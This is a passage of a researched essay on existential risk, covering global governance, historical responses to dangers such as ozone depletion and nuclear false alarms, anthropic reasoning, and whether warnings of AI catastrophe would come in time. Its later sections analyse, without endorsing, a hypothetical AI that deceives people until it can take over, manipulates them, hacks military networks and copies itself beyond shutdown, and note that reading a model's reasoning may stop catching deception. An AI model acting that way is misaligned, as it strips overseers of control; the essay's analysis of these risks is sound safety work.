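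He describes two kinds of power that could protect humanity. *Preventive policing* would stop individuals and small groups before they acted. *Global governance* would stop states from attacking one another, racing or leaving safety measures to others. Neither power is enough against every danger, because a country with perfect policing could still start a war, and a world government without effective police could still fail to stop a terrorist. His most extreme illustration is a world where everyone wears a device that records sound and video, AI checks the recordings, and officers intervene if someone appears to be preparing a disaster.

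But such a government could itself cause an existential catastrophe. States have killed millions of their own citizens, and a world government would have no foreign rivals to resist it, while its victims would have no other country to flee to. A small group might capture it and use its surveillance to stay in power permanently. The government might also build dangerous weapons to maintain control, and it might suppress inventions that could protect people. For example, cheap vaccines could reduce the danger from engineered pathogens without anyone watching every laboratory.

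A government with the power to solve a problem may also use that power badly. Governments already subsidise harmful activities within their own borders, where they have all the authority they need. A world government would face similar pressure from interest groups, and its mistakes would affect everyone.

The danger from a world government could easily cancel its benefit. Suppose dangerous technologies have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and a world government would reduce that to 1%. If the government had more than about a 9% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, humanity would be no safer with it.

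Bostrom warns that building a system capable of totalitarian control creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way, and he doesn't claim that universal surveillance would be desirable overall. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, though other reasons could outweigh it. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and letting officials see only the information they need. This would make abuse harder, but the parties could still collude, and getting them all to agree may take too long in an emergency.

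More limited powers may be enough when only a few actors can cause the disaster. If a weapon requires a large factory and rare materials, inspectors can watch the factories and suppliers and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom accepts that limited measures can help, but warns that they protect against only some dangers and perhaps only for a while. As a technology becomes cheaper, there are more people to watch, and each of them has to be less likely to cause a disaster for the total risk to stay the same. Keeping dangerous materials scarce, or developing a defence before the technology spreads, can therefore reduce how much power anyone needs over everyone else.

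## Weighing the record of past dangers

Game theory and small experiments can help identify what makes a response difficult, but we need historical cases to learn how often people succeed. It is easy to choose cases that support either view, such as the ozone layer for people who trust institutions and the outbreak of war in 1914 for people who don't. One of Schubert's readers objected that a few chosen examples can't show how often people sleepwalk into disaster.

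A fair sample would start from a complete list of serious dangers, including those that faded without anyone doing much. Nobody has such a list, but it helps to compare a famous case with similar ones. Judging disease eradication campaigns by smallpox alone would overstate how often they succeed, because smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide in 1955 and gave up that goal in 1969. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, has missed its target date of 2000 by more than two decades.

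It also helps to ask the same five questions about every case, whichever side it seems to favour:

- Was the danger visible, so that people could see or measure it before it did most of its harm?
- How many actors had to agree?
- Was there a cheap substitute for the dangerous thing, or a cheap remedy?
- How long did it take to get from a credible warning to effective action?
- Could people have recovered if the response had failed?

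### Four successes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025).

Ten years later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the lowest reading for each year in Dobson units, which measure the amount of ozone overhead. Before 1979 nobody had observed less than 220. The low was 194 in 1979 and 124 in 1985.

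Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. The first version required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments banned them. The large manufacturers could make substitutes, and a ban on CFCs would give them a market for those substitutes. Countries have now phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

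The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and the damage continued long after that because CFCs last for decades. The ozone hole kept deepening until 1994, when the reading fell to 73. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the chemicals peaked over Antarctica around 2000. They have since fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level, and a 2022 assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would recover by around 2066. Such a slow response was survivable only because the damage was gradual and reversible.

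A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the treaty works. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica were ideal for ozone loss. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, quotes an estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak. The right way to judge a response is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Scientists can do this for the ozone hole because they understand the chemistry, but for most dangers nobody knows what would have happened.

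Luck helped too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have built its products around bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, and bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

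Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but countries didn't agree to eradicate the disease until 1959, and the campaign had little money until WHO intensified it in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of vaccine.

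Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-participant problem, since one country with the disease could infect the rest. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, for reasons that don't apply to malaria. The virus lived only in humans, and almost everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around it. The vaccine also survived hot weather and protected people for years after a single dose.

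The search for large asteroids needed only one willing agency. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set a ten-year goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and reached it around 2010. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers had found fewer than half by the deadline. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

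The search found no large asteroid on course to hit Earth in the next century. That lowers *h*, the risk without a response, but *q*, the reliability of the response, is almost untested because nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid that was going to hit us. The search does show that a government will pay for a cheap precaution against a disaster nobody has experienced, which is encouraging given Wiener's reasons for expecting people to neglect such dangers.

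The Year 2000 computer repairs are harder to judge. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, publicised the problem in a 1993 article. The world then spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on it, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy and Russia, started late and spent far less, yet had hardly more trouble. They argue that if the repairs had prevented a disaster, those countries should have had one. Defenders of the repairs reply that such countries depended less on computers and received software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. They can also point to faults that the repairs missed. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

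A quiet New Year means only that *h*(1 − *q*) was small, either because *h* was small or because *q* was large. The experience of Italy and Russia suggests that a worldwide catastrophe was never likely, and the Sheffield error suggests that the repairs prevented a lot of smaller harm. Either way, the problem was unusually easy to act on, because everyone knew the date and a bank that repaired its own computers got most of the benefit.

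### Three failures and near-failures

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union was one of three countries responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of weapons laboratories disguised as a civilian drug industry. The whole Soviet bioweapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

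In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, so foreign governments that suspected a weapons leak could not prove it. A senior scientist at Biopreparat, part of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 20 years after the treaty was signed. The treaty did little to expose the programme, which came to light because of defectors and the end of the Soviet Union.

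Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, said after moving to the United States that the programme had produced smallpox virus by the ton. Countries had by then stopped vaccinating because international cooperation had eradicated the disease, and that success made the weapon more dangerous.

Nuclear false alarms gave people much less time. Four are well known:

- In November 1979, test data got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack.
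- In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the same system report incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing.
- In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.
- In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch, but the message hadn't reached them. Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

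In both American cases, officers checked other sensors, which showed no attack. Petrov had no such confirmation and had to rely on his judgement. The Americans learned from one of their near misses and moved their testing to a separate site. But the alarms also show that warning systems on both sides could produce convincing evidence of an attack that wasn't happening.

Governments had spent years planning for a pandemic before COVID-19 arrived. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown how dangerous a new coronavirus could be, and governments adopted stronger international health rules in 2005. In 2016, Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic. In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked the United States the best-prepared country in the world and Britain second.

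China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019. When WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, the virus had already reached more than a dozen other countries. WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. The United States and Britain did worse than many countries below them in the ranking. Britain had planned mainly for influenza, an example of Lila Ibrahim's point that a society may prepare for the wrong danger.

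Other parts of the response worked well. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. Nobody had ever developed a vaccine against a new disease so quickly. Several teams worked on different designs at once, so the world didn't depend on any one of them. New Zealand and Taiwan also kept deaths very low in the first year by controlling their borders and tracing contacts, so containment was possible, at least for islands that acted early.

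### What separates the cases

| Case | Visible? | Who had to act | Cheap substitute or remedy? | From warning to effective action | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Yes, with instruments | A few producing countries first, then nearly all | Yes | 13 years to a treaty | Yes, over many decades |
| Smallpox | Yes | Every country with cases | Yes, a vaccine | 18 years from the 1959 decision | Yes |
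| Large asteroids | Yes, with telescopes | One agency | Yes for the search | About 30 years to find most of them | Perhaps not |
| Year 2000 repairs | Yes, with a known date | Each organisation, mostly for itself | Affordable repairs | About 6 years | Yes |
| Soviet bioweapons | No | One government, which hid its work | Yes, it already had nuclear weapons | 20 years to an admission | Unclear |
| Nuclear false alarms | Misleading signals | A few officers and leaders | No | Minutes available | Doubtful |
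| COVID-19 | Yes, after it had begun to spread | Nearly every country | Not until the vaccines | 11 months to a vaccine, 17 years after SARS | Yes |

The number of actors doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Nearly every country had to help with ozone and smallpox, while a single government ran the Soviet programme and a single officer could have made a false alarm much worse.

Being able to see what others were doing seems to matter more. In 2018, scientists studying air samples reported that somebody was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply within about two years. Nobody had a similar way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the weapons treaty.

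A cheap substitute helped protect the ozone layer, but a substitute wasn't enough to make the Soviet government give up its germ weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but it kept the germ weapons when it could cheat without getting caught.

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how fast the danger moves. Thirteen years was quick enough for ozone, but COVID-19 spread around the world in weeks, so governments needed to have most of their defences ready beforehand. How we judge a response also depends on when we start counting. Producing a COVID-19 vaccine in eleven months was a triumph, but governments had prepared poorly in the 17 years since SARS.

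These patterns fit what game theory predicts, though seven famous cases can't establish them. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together. The ozone treaty had good measurements, affordable substitutes, few producers and trade penalties for countries that stayed out, so we can't tell from this case which of these were necessary. We also can't infer a *q* of 57% from four successes out of seven, since someone choosing seven other cases could easily get a different fraction.

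### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

Another way to use history is to count the years in which nothing happened. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945, which makes 81 years. If the annual risk of nuclear war were always *r*, and each year were independent, the probability of getting through 81 years would be (1 − *r*)^81. Setting this to 5% gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 3.6%

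So at 95% confidence, the record is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 3.6%. This is the largest risk we can't reject by that standard, and it isn't a best estimate. Other values of *r* show how little the record narrows things down:

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
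| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 99.5% |

We can safely reject 10%. But the record fits 0.1% only about twice as well as 1%, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now favour 0.1% by about 2 to 1. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of peace.

The real risk hasn't been constant either. It was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most years since, and it may rise again. An average over quiet and dangerous years is a poor guide to the risk in the next crisis.

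The false alarms add only limited reassurance. Four alarms without a war are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 53% that such an alarm leads to war. Judging by how officers check alarms, the actual chance is probably much lower, but four alarms are far too few to show this.

Natural dangers have a much longer record, because humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that we would be a million times more likely to survive that long if the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 100 million than if it were about 1 in 14,000. We have no comparable record for engineered pathogens or advanced AI, and we can infer almost nothing about their risks from having survived asteroids.

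### The anthropic shadow

Reasoning from survival may have a deeper problem, because nobody can look back on a record that ends in extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the frequency of disasters in our past misleadingly low. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the part of history that no observer could have seen.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in some period, about 500 would have one. If the inhabitants had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, about 50 of those 500 planets would still have people. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, about 550 would have people who could study their past, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, would find an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher.

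In general, if *P* is the chance of a disaster and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This share approaches zero as *Q* does, whatever *P* is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Asteroid craters may illustrate how our own existence limits what we can learn from past dangers. Nobody could find a crater left by a 100-kilometre asteroid in the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented us from existing. The absence of such a crater therefore arguably doesn't show that these impacts are vanishingly rare. Evidence that doesn't come from Earth's past is less affected by this problem. For example, we can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what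 we know about the stars around us.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already tried to avoid the problem for events that would sterilise whole planets. If such events were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could strike. Earth formed fairly late, so these events are probably rare. Ćirković and colleagues report the resulting rate as less than one per billion years.

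The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this worry rests on a mistake. Thomas agrees that survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk would suggest. But survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out once we count that evidence.

For example, suppose people on one planet look back over 11 periods and find a single volcanic eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

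If they take their survival for granted, one eruption in 11 periods favours a frequency of 1 in 2 over 1 in 11 by about 4 to 1. This is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But their ancestors would have survived all 11 periods only 0.14% of the time at 1 in 2, compared with 39% of the time at 1 in 11, so their survival favours 1 in 11 by about 280 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1 in 11, which is exactly the frequency they observed, by about 72 to 1.

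Thomas compares the mistake to neglecting a base rate, such as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. He also explains why the idea of a shadow is tempting. If you fish in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, catching only big fish isn't evidence of whether the pond has small ones. But if you know that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that it has no small fish. You couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't determine what you should believe.

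To test whether it matters that we would not exist if the disaster had happened, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have been alive to see humanity die out, so she can treat our survival as ordinary evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, a human, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas can't see how that could tell Jack anything about volcanoes.

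The reply that Thomas takes most seriously concerns people who don't know who they are. Such a person is more likely to turn out to be Jack, for example, in a world with few people than in one with many. Learning "I am Jack" could then shift their belief towards worlds with smaller populations, and so towards early extinction. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about coin flips shouldn't depend on how many people the flip causes to exist. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also rejected the effect, though its author was "extremely uncertain".

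Thomas seems right that survival should count as evidence like anything else. Applied to planet-sterilising events, his argument even gives a more reassuring answer than Tegmark and Bostrom's method. Their method puts the typical gap between such events at no less than 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence, while counting the time since the Big Bang as evidence raises that minimum to 4.5 billion.

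For nuclear war, the dispute makes little difference. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was 50%, and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one. By the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, 47% of surviving worlds would have a war in their past, so the shadow would hide very little of the risk. Survivors of a war would have a record of it. The main problem is that 81 years is a short time, and this remains a problem even if Thomas is completely right.

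Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards, and they note that we usually can't learn much from deep history about dangers that people create. If a technology has existed for five years, we have only five years of evidence about it, whatever we think about anthropic shadows.

### Whether the precedents are similar enough

People who agree on all of these facts can still disagree about which ones are relevant. To estimate how likely a response is to work, we compare the new danger with a group of earlier ones, its *reference class*. Someone who treats advanced AI as an industrial hazard will compare it with CFCs, and someone who treats it as a military technology will compare it with nuclear and biological weapons, so they will reach very different forecasts. The five questions are more useful than either label because we can answer them directly for the new danger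 and then look for past cases with similar answers.

The most serious difference is that few of the precedents threatened extinction. Smallpox had killed people for thousands of years before anyone eradicated it. Governments signed the ozone treaty after the hole had appeared, and the world is better at making coronavirus vaccines because of COVID-19. In each case people learned from harm that had already happened.

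A success rate calculated from such cases can be badly misleading. Suppose societies stop a new kind of disaster half the time on the first occasion and 95% of the time after that, because they have learned from it. If the danger returns ten times, they will stop it about 90% of the time on average. But if the first failure would kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, so the relevant figure is the 50% chance of stopping it the first time.

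Nuclear warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms, even though nuclear war threatened the leaders on both sides. This weakens the optimistic argument that governments might try much harder when everyone's survival is at stake. Governments can also learn from smaller accidents, as the Americans did when they moved their tests, but only if the danger causes smaller accidents first and people hear about them. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk leak for 13 years.

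People have also acted before a first disaster. NASA began searching for large asteroids though nobody alive had seen one hit Earth, and programmers repaired most of the world's important computers before 2000. In both cases, experts could work out in advance what would go wrong and when. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead, and programmers knew which night the dates would change.

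## Judging whether a warning will come in time

For most dangers, experts can't calculate a date. People who still expect a warning usually argue that a catastrophe would need several steps, that some would be hard to miss, and that people could stop at any of them. This *checkpoint argument* supports premise 1 of the case for relying on others, that the danger will become visible before it's too late to act.

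### The checkpoint argument

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers, apply the argument to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is better than people at almost any mental task. In their essay *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), they assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds such an AI, and ask how it could wipe out humanity. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment.

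They think people would have chances to intervene on each of these routes. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have a reason to get rid of them only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and other industries. That would take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software, and people could reconsider at each major step. AI can't hunt people down unless it controls weapons of mass destruction, and people can oppose giving it that control. It could damage the climate only by using far more energy, and the data centres that would use it "do not build themselves".

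Richards and colleagues conclude that "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming more credible. Until then, they think some research is worthwhile, but extinction from AI shouldn't be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which society spends little on preventing because it's so unlikely. But astronomers had already searched for the large asteroids by the time Richards and colleagues made that comparison. The equivalent for AI would be to fund thorough monitoring of the checkpoints before deciding that the danger isn't yet a priority.

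AI's dependence on people also protects people only from extinction. An AI that needed them to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them free, and permanent subjugation would still be an existential catastrophe.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. They draw on the essay and on two shorter versions. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an imaginary doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. In outline:

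1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of control over the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. People who reach a checkpoint have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points.

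Swoboda and colleagues accept that important checkpoints exist, but they doubt most of those listed in premise 2. Of these, only the decision to build comes before the superintelligence exists. After that, it might earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks through flaws nobody else had found, and store copies of itself in many places. It wouldn't need anyone's permission, so people might never get the opportunity described in premise 3.

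Part of this objection follows from the definition of a superintelligence. If it is better than people at planning and persuasion, it will outwit its guards in a thought experiment. The objection is weaker when the superintelligence has to take physical steps, since even a brilliant planner needs time to build factories.

Swoboda and colleagues find the remaining checkpoint, the decision to build, more promising. For it to work, people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Recognising the danger looks hard, because new AI models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and tools for examining how a model works can produce plausible but false explanations. Cooperation looks no easier. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, no leading company joined.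 This is fairly weak evidence that companies wouldn't cooperate in the face of a recognised danger, because they may not have believed those models were dangerous. Their reactions to real incidents since then are a better guide.

Even if every premise is true, line 4 means only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. They may still miss the warning signs at every checkpoint. The checkpoints also aren't independent chances to act if the same officials judge all of them using the same information.

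### Gradual progress and slow adoption

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a more careful reason to expect warnings. In August 2019 he made an "extremely rough" guess, reported in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on humanity's long-term future. Bergal (2019) called this chance unusually large in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*.

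Shah's main reason was that AI would develop gradually. He expected systems to fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers to correct the cause. He pointed out that researchers did a lot of work on fairness after people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly. He also expected developers to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

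Shah assumed that ordinary AI researchers would keep noticing and fixing failures. The other 10% therefore already includes a large part of the response, so it isn't *h*, the risk if nobody did anything further. It also leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to build weapons.

Shah's optimism depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more, though he trusted this number even less than his others. If his overall estimate of 10% allows for such a jump, he must give it a probability of at most 1 in 7, since a seventh of 70% is 10%. He stressed that progress is gradual if no system is vastly more capable than the one before, even if a long series of small improvements takes only a few months.

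By December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level abilities across most tasks). Speaking for himself on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he still thought it plausible but unlikely that AI would develop goals disastrously different from ours, and he still expected to see many of the problems in advance. But current models' good behavior didn't reassure him much, because the problems that worried him begin when people can no longer follow a system's reasoning, and AI wasn't yet capable enough for that to happen.

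He was less confident about governments. In interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Shah expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, over years rather than months. Safety research could speed up too, since it uses much the same skills. Governance needs different skills, and Shah suspects that the people who do it won't want to hand much of the work to AI. His judgement is therefore a reason to expect researchers to keep up, but not a reason to expect lawmakers to.

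The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will have much longer. Their Knight Columbia essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects scenarios in which AI progress suddenly accelerates. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, summarises their view as saying that the speed of change depends on how fast people adopt a technology, not on how fast others invent it. Electricity, cars and the internet all spread only as people built infrastructure and changed how they worked. In his slides for the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", and his verdict on preparation for catastrophic risks is "We have work to do but we're on track."

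*AI as Normal Technology* also argues against planning too far ahead, on the grounds that people will be better able to prepare for later developments once the nearer ones have happened. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI like past technologies.

Slow adoption protects people best from dangers that require AI to be in widespread use, such as the fully automated economy that Richards and colleagues describe. It protects them less from dangers created by a few fast adopters. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new diagnostic system, but an accident inside an AI company could happen long before then.

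Past adaptation is still some evidence that institutions can adapt again. Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators for managing hazards. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if a technology's power grows faster than people's ability to control it.

### Signs that people miss or dispute

A system that pursued its own goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, and people would then pass the checkpoint without noticing anything wrong. Shah argued in 2019 that earlier systems would reveal the problem. He found it hard to imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a less capable system trying to deceive them. But in 2025 he acknowledged that an AI that knows when it will be able to take over could wait until then, so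 safety methods have to keep working past a point that nobody can safely test.

Having several chances to catch a deceptive AI is more reassuring if different systems make different mistakes. If ten successive versions each have an independent 30% chance of getting caught, people will catch at least one of them 97% of the time. That falls to 30% if the versions are so alike that either all of them get caught or none do.

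One way to catch a deceptive model is to read the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Wiblin reports that many people worry this could stop working within a year or two, while Shah's median estimate is four to five years. Either way, people could lose this source of warnings before the danger is greatest.

Shah also described how, without any deception, people might hand over one decision after another because AI makes better decisions, until AI runs the economy and people have little say in it. Each step could be sensible by itself, and none would seem like the time to stop.

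People who see the same warning sign may disagree about what it means. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI scientists, judge the danger so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. The two groups of forecasters in the 2023 project also drew different conclusions from the same imagined disasters.

People don't have to agree on what a sign means if they have already agreed on what to do when it appears. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone leaves and finds out later whether there was a fire. A regulator could require a halt whenever tests show that a model can copy itself onto outside computers, without first deciding whether the model ever would. A company could still dispute the test, but that is a narrower argument than one about whether AI threatens humanity.

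### Fixes that remove the warning

Shah expects researchers to fix small failures. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that such fixes could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Without it she would break a few bones, but the chalk may let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her.

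The version for AI has four premises:

1. AI will at some point cause a serious failure, for example one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

By this reasoning, we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, since it seems sound but leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They think it is surprisingly hard to refute.

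An optimist could reject premise 1 by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure relies on fallible people and equipment. They also argue that safety has to be almost perfect, which gets harder and harder, while causing damage takes no precision, and that danger will sometimes get ahead even if the two are evenly matched on average. They think the same problems limit attempts to reduce the damage after a failure.

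One weakness of the argument is its focus on the *first* failure. A fall ends the climb, but an AI accident that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. The world would then suffer the small disaster and still face the large one. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will destroy a town instead of a village, but of course we should still save it. They answer that AI is different because later disasters aren't certain, and that destroying the village might lead the town to improve its defences.

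That answer works only if people respond well to the small disaster. The case against fixing small failures therefore depends on institutions learning from large ones. Someone who doubts that they will has little reason to leave small failures unfixed.

A more modest worry remains, which is that a superficial fix can hide a danger without removing it. Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of causing a serious accident while AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and people respond to such an accident by removing the flaw 60% of the time. The flaw then remains 70% of the time. If a quick patch cuts the chance of the early accident to 5% but leaves the flaw in place, the flaw remains 97% of the time. In this example, patching still makes a catastrophe less likely than not patching if at least 28% of patches remove the flaw itself, and it also prevents most of the early accidents.

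Shah described a similar disagreement in 2019. He expected researchers to correct the underlying problem, but knew that others expected them to "hack around it" and release the system again. He said that historical case studies of how people have handled new technologies could change his mind. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by publishing each failure along with the fix, so that others can learn from it without having the accident themselves.

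### Warnings that people overrule

People sometimes receive a clear warning from the right experts and go ahead anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) mentions ships' captains who don't slow down for icebergs, and recounts the *Challenger* disaster. The space shuttle exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster rockets.

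Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official responded, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled the engineers, and NASA went ahead.

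NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster couldn't show which figure was right, because even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there was a 79% chance that 24 flights in a row would succeed.

The philosopher Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency rooms already work this way because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Many of the people they treat as possible heart attack patients turn out to be fine.

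With a low bar, most warnings will be false. If only one in a hundred is real, an institution that responds fully to all of them will waste its effort 99 times, and people may stop listening before the real one. Emergency rooms can tolerate false alarms because checking a patient costs fairly little. Price's principle is therefore most convincing as a reason to investigate unlikely dangers, but an expensive response may need stronger evidence.

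The warning about *Challenger* had some advantages that warnings about a new technology may lack. Everyone knew who was responsible for the launch, and the engineers had designed the part they were worried about. When Price wrote, he thought AI had no institutions with comparable authority to judge such warnings.

Rivals may also keep racing even if they believe a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race to build AGI. In the model, a disaster would hurt the winner and loser equally, so the harm cancels out when each side compares leading with following. A warning shot that makes the disaster look worse therefore changes little by itself.

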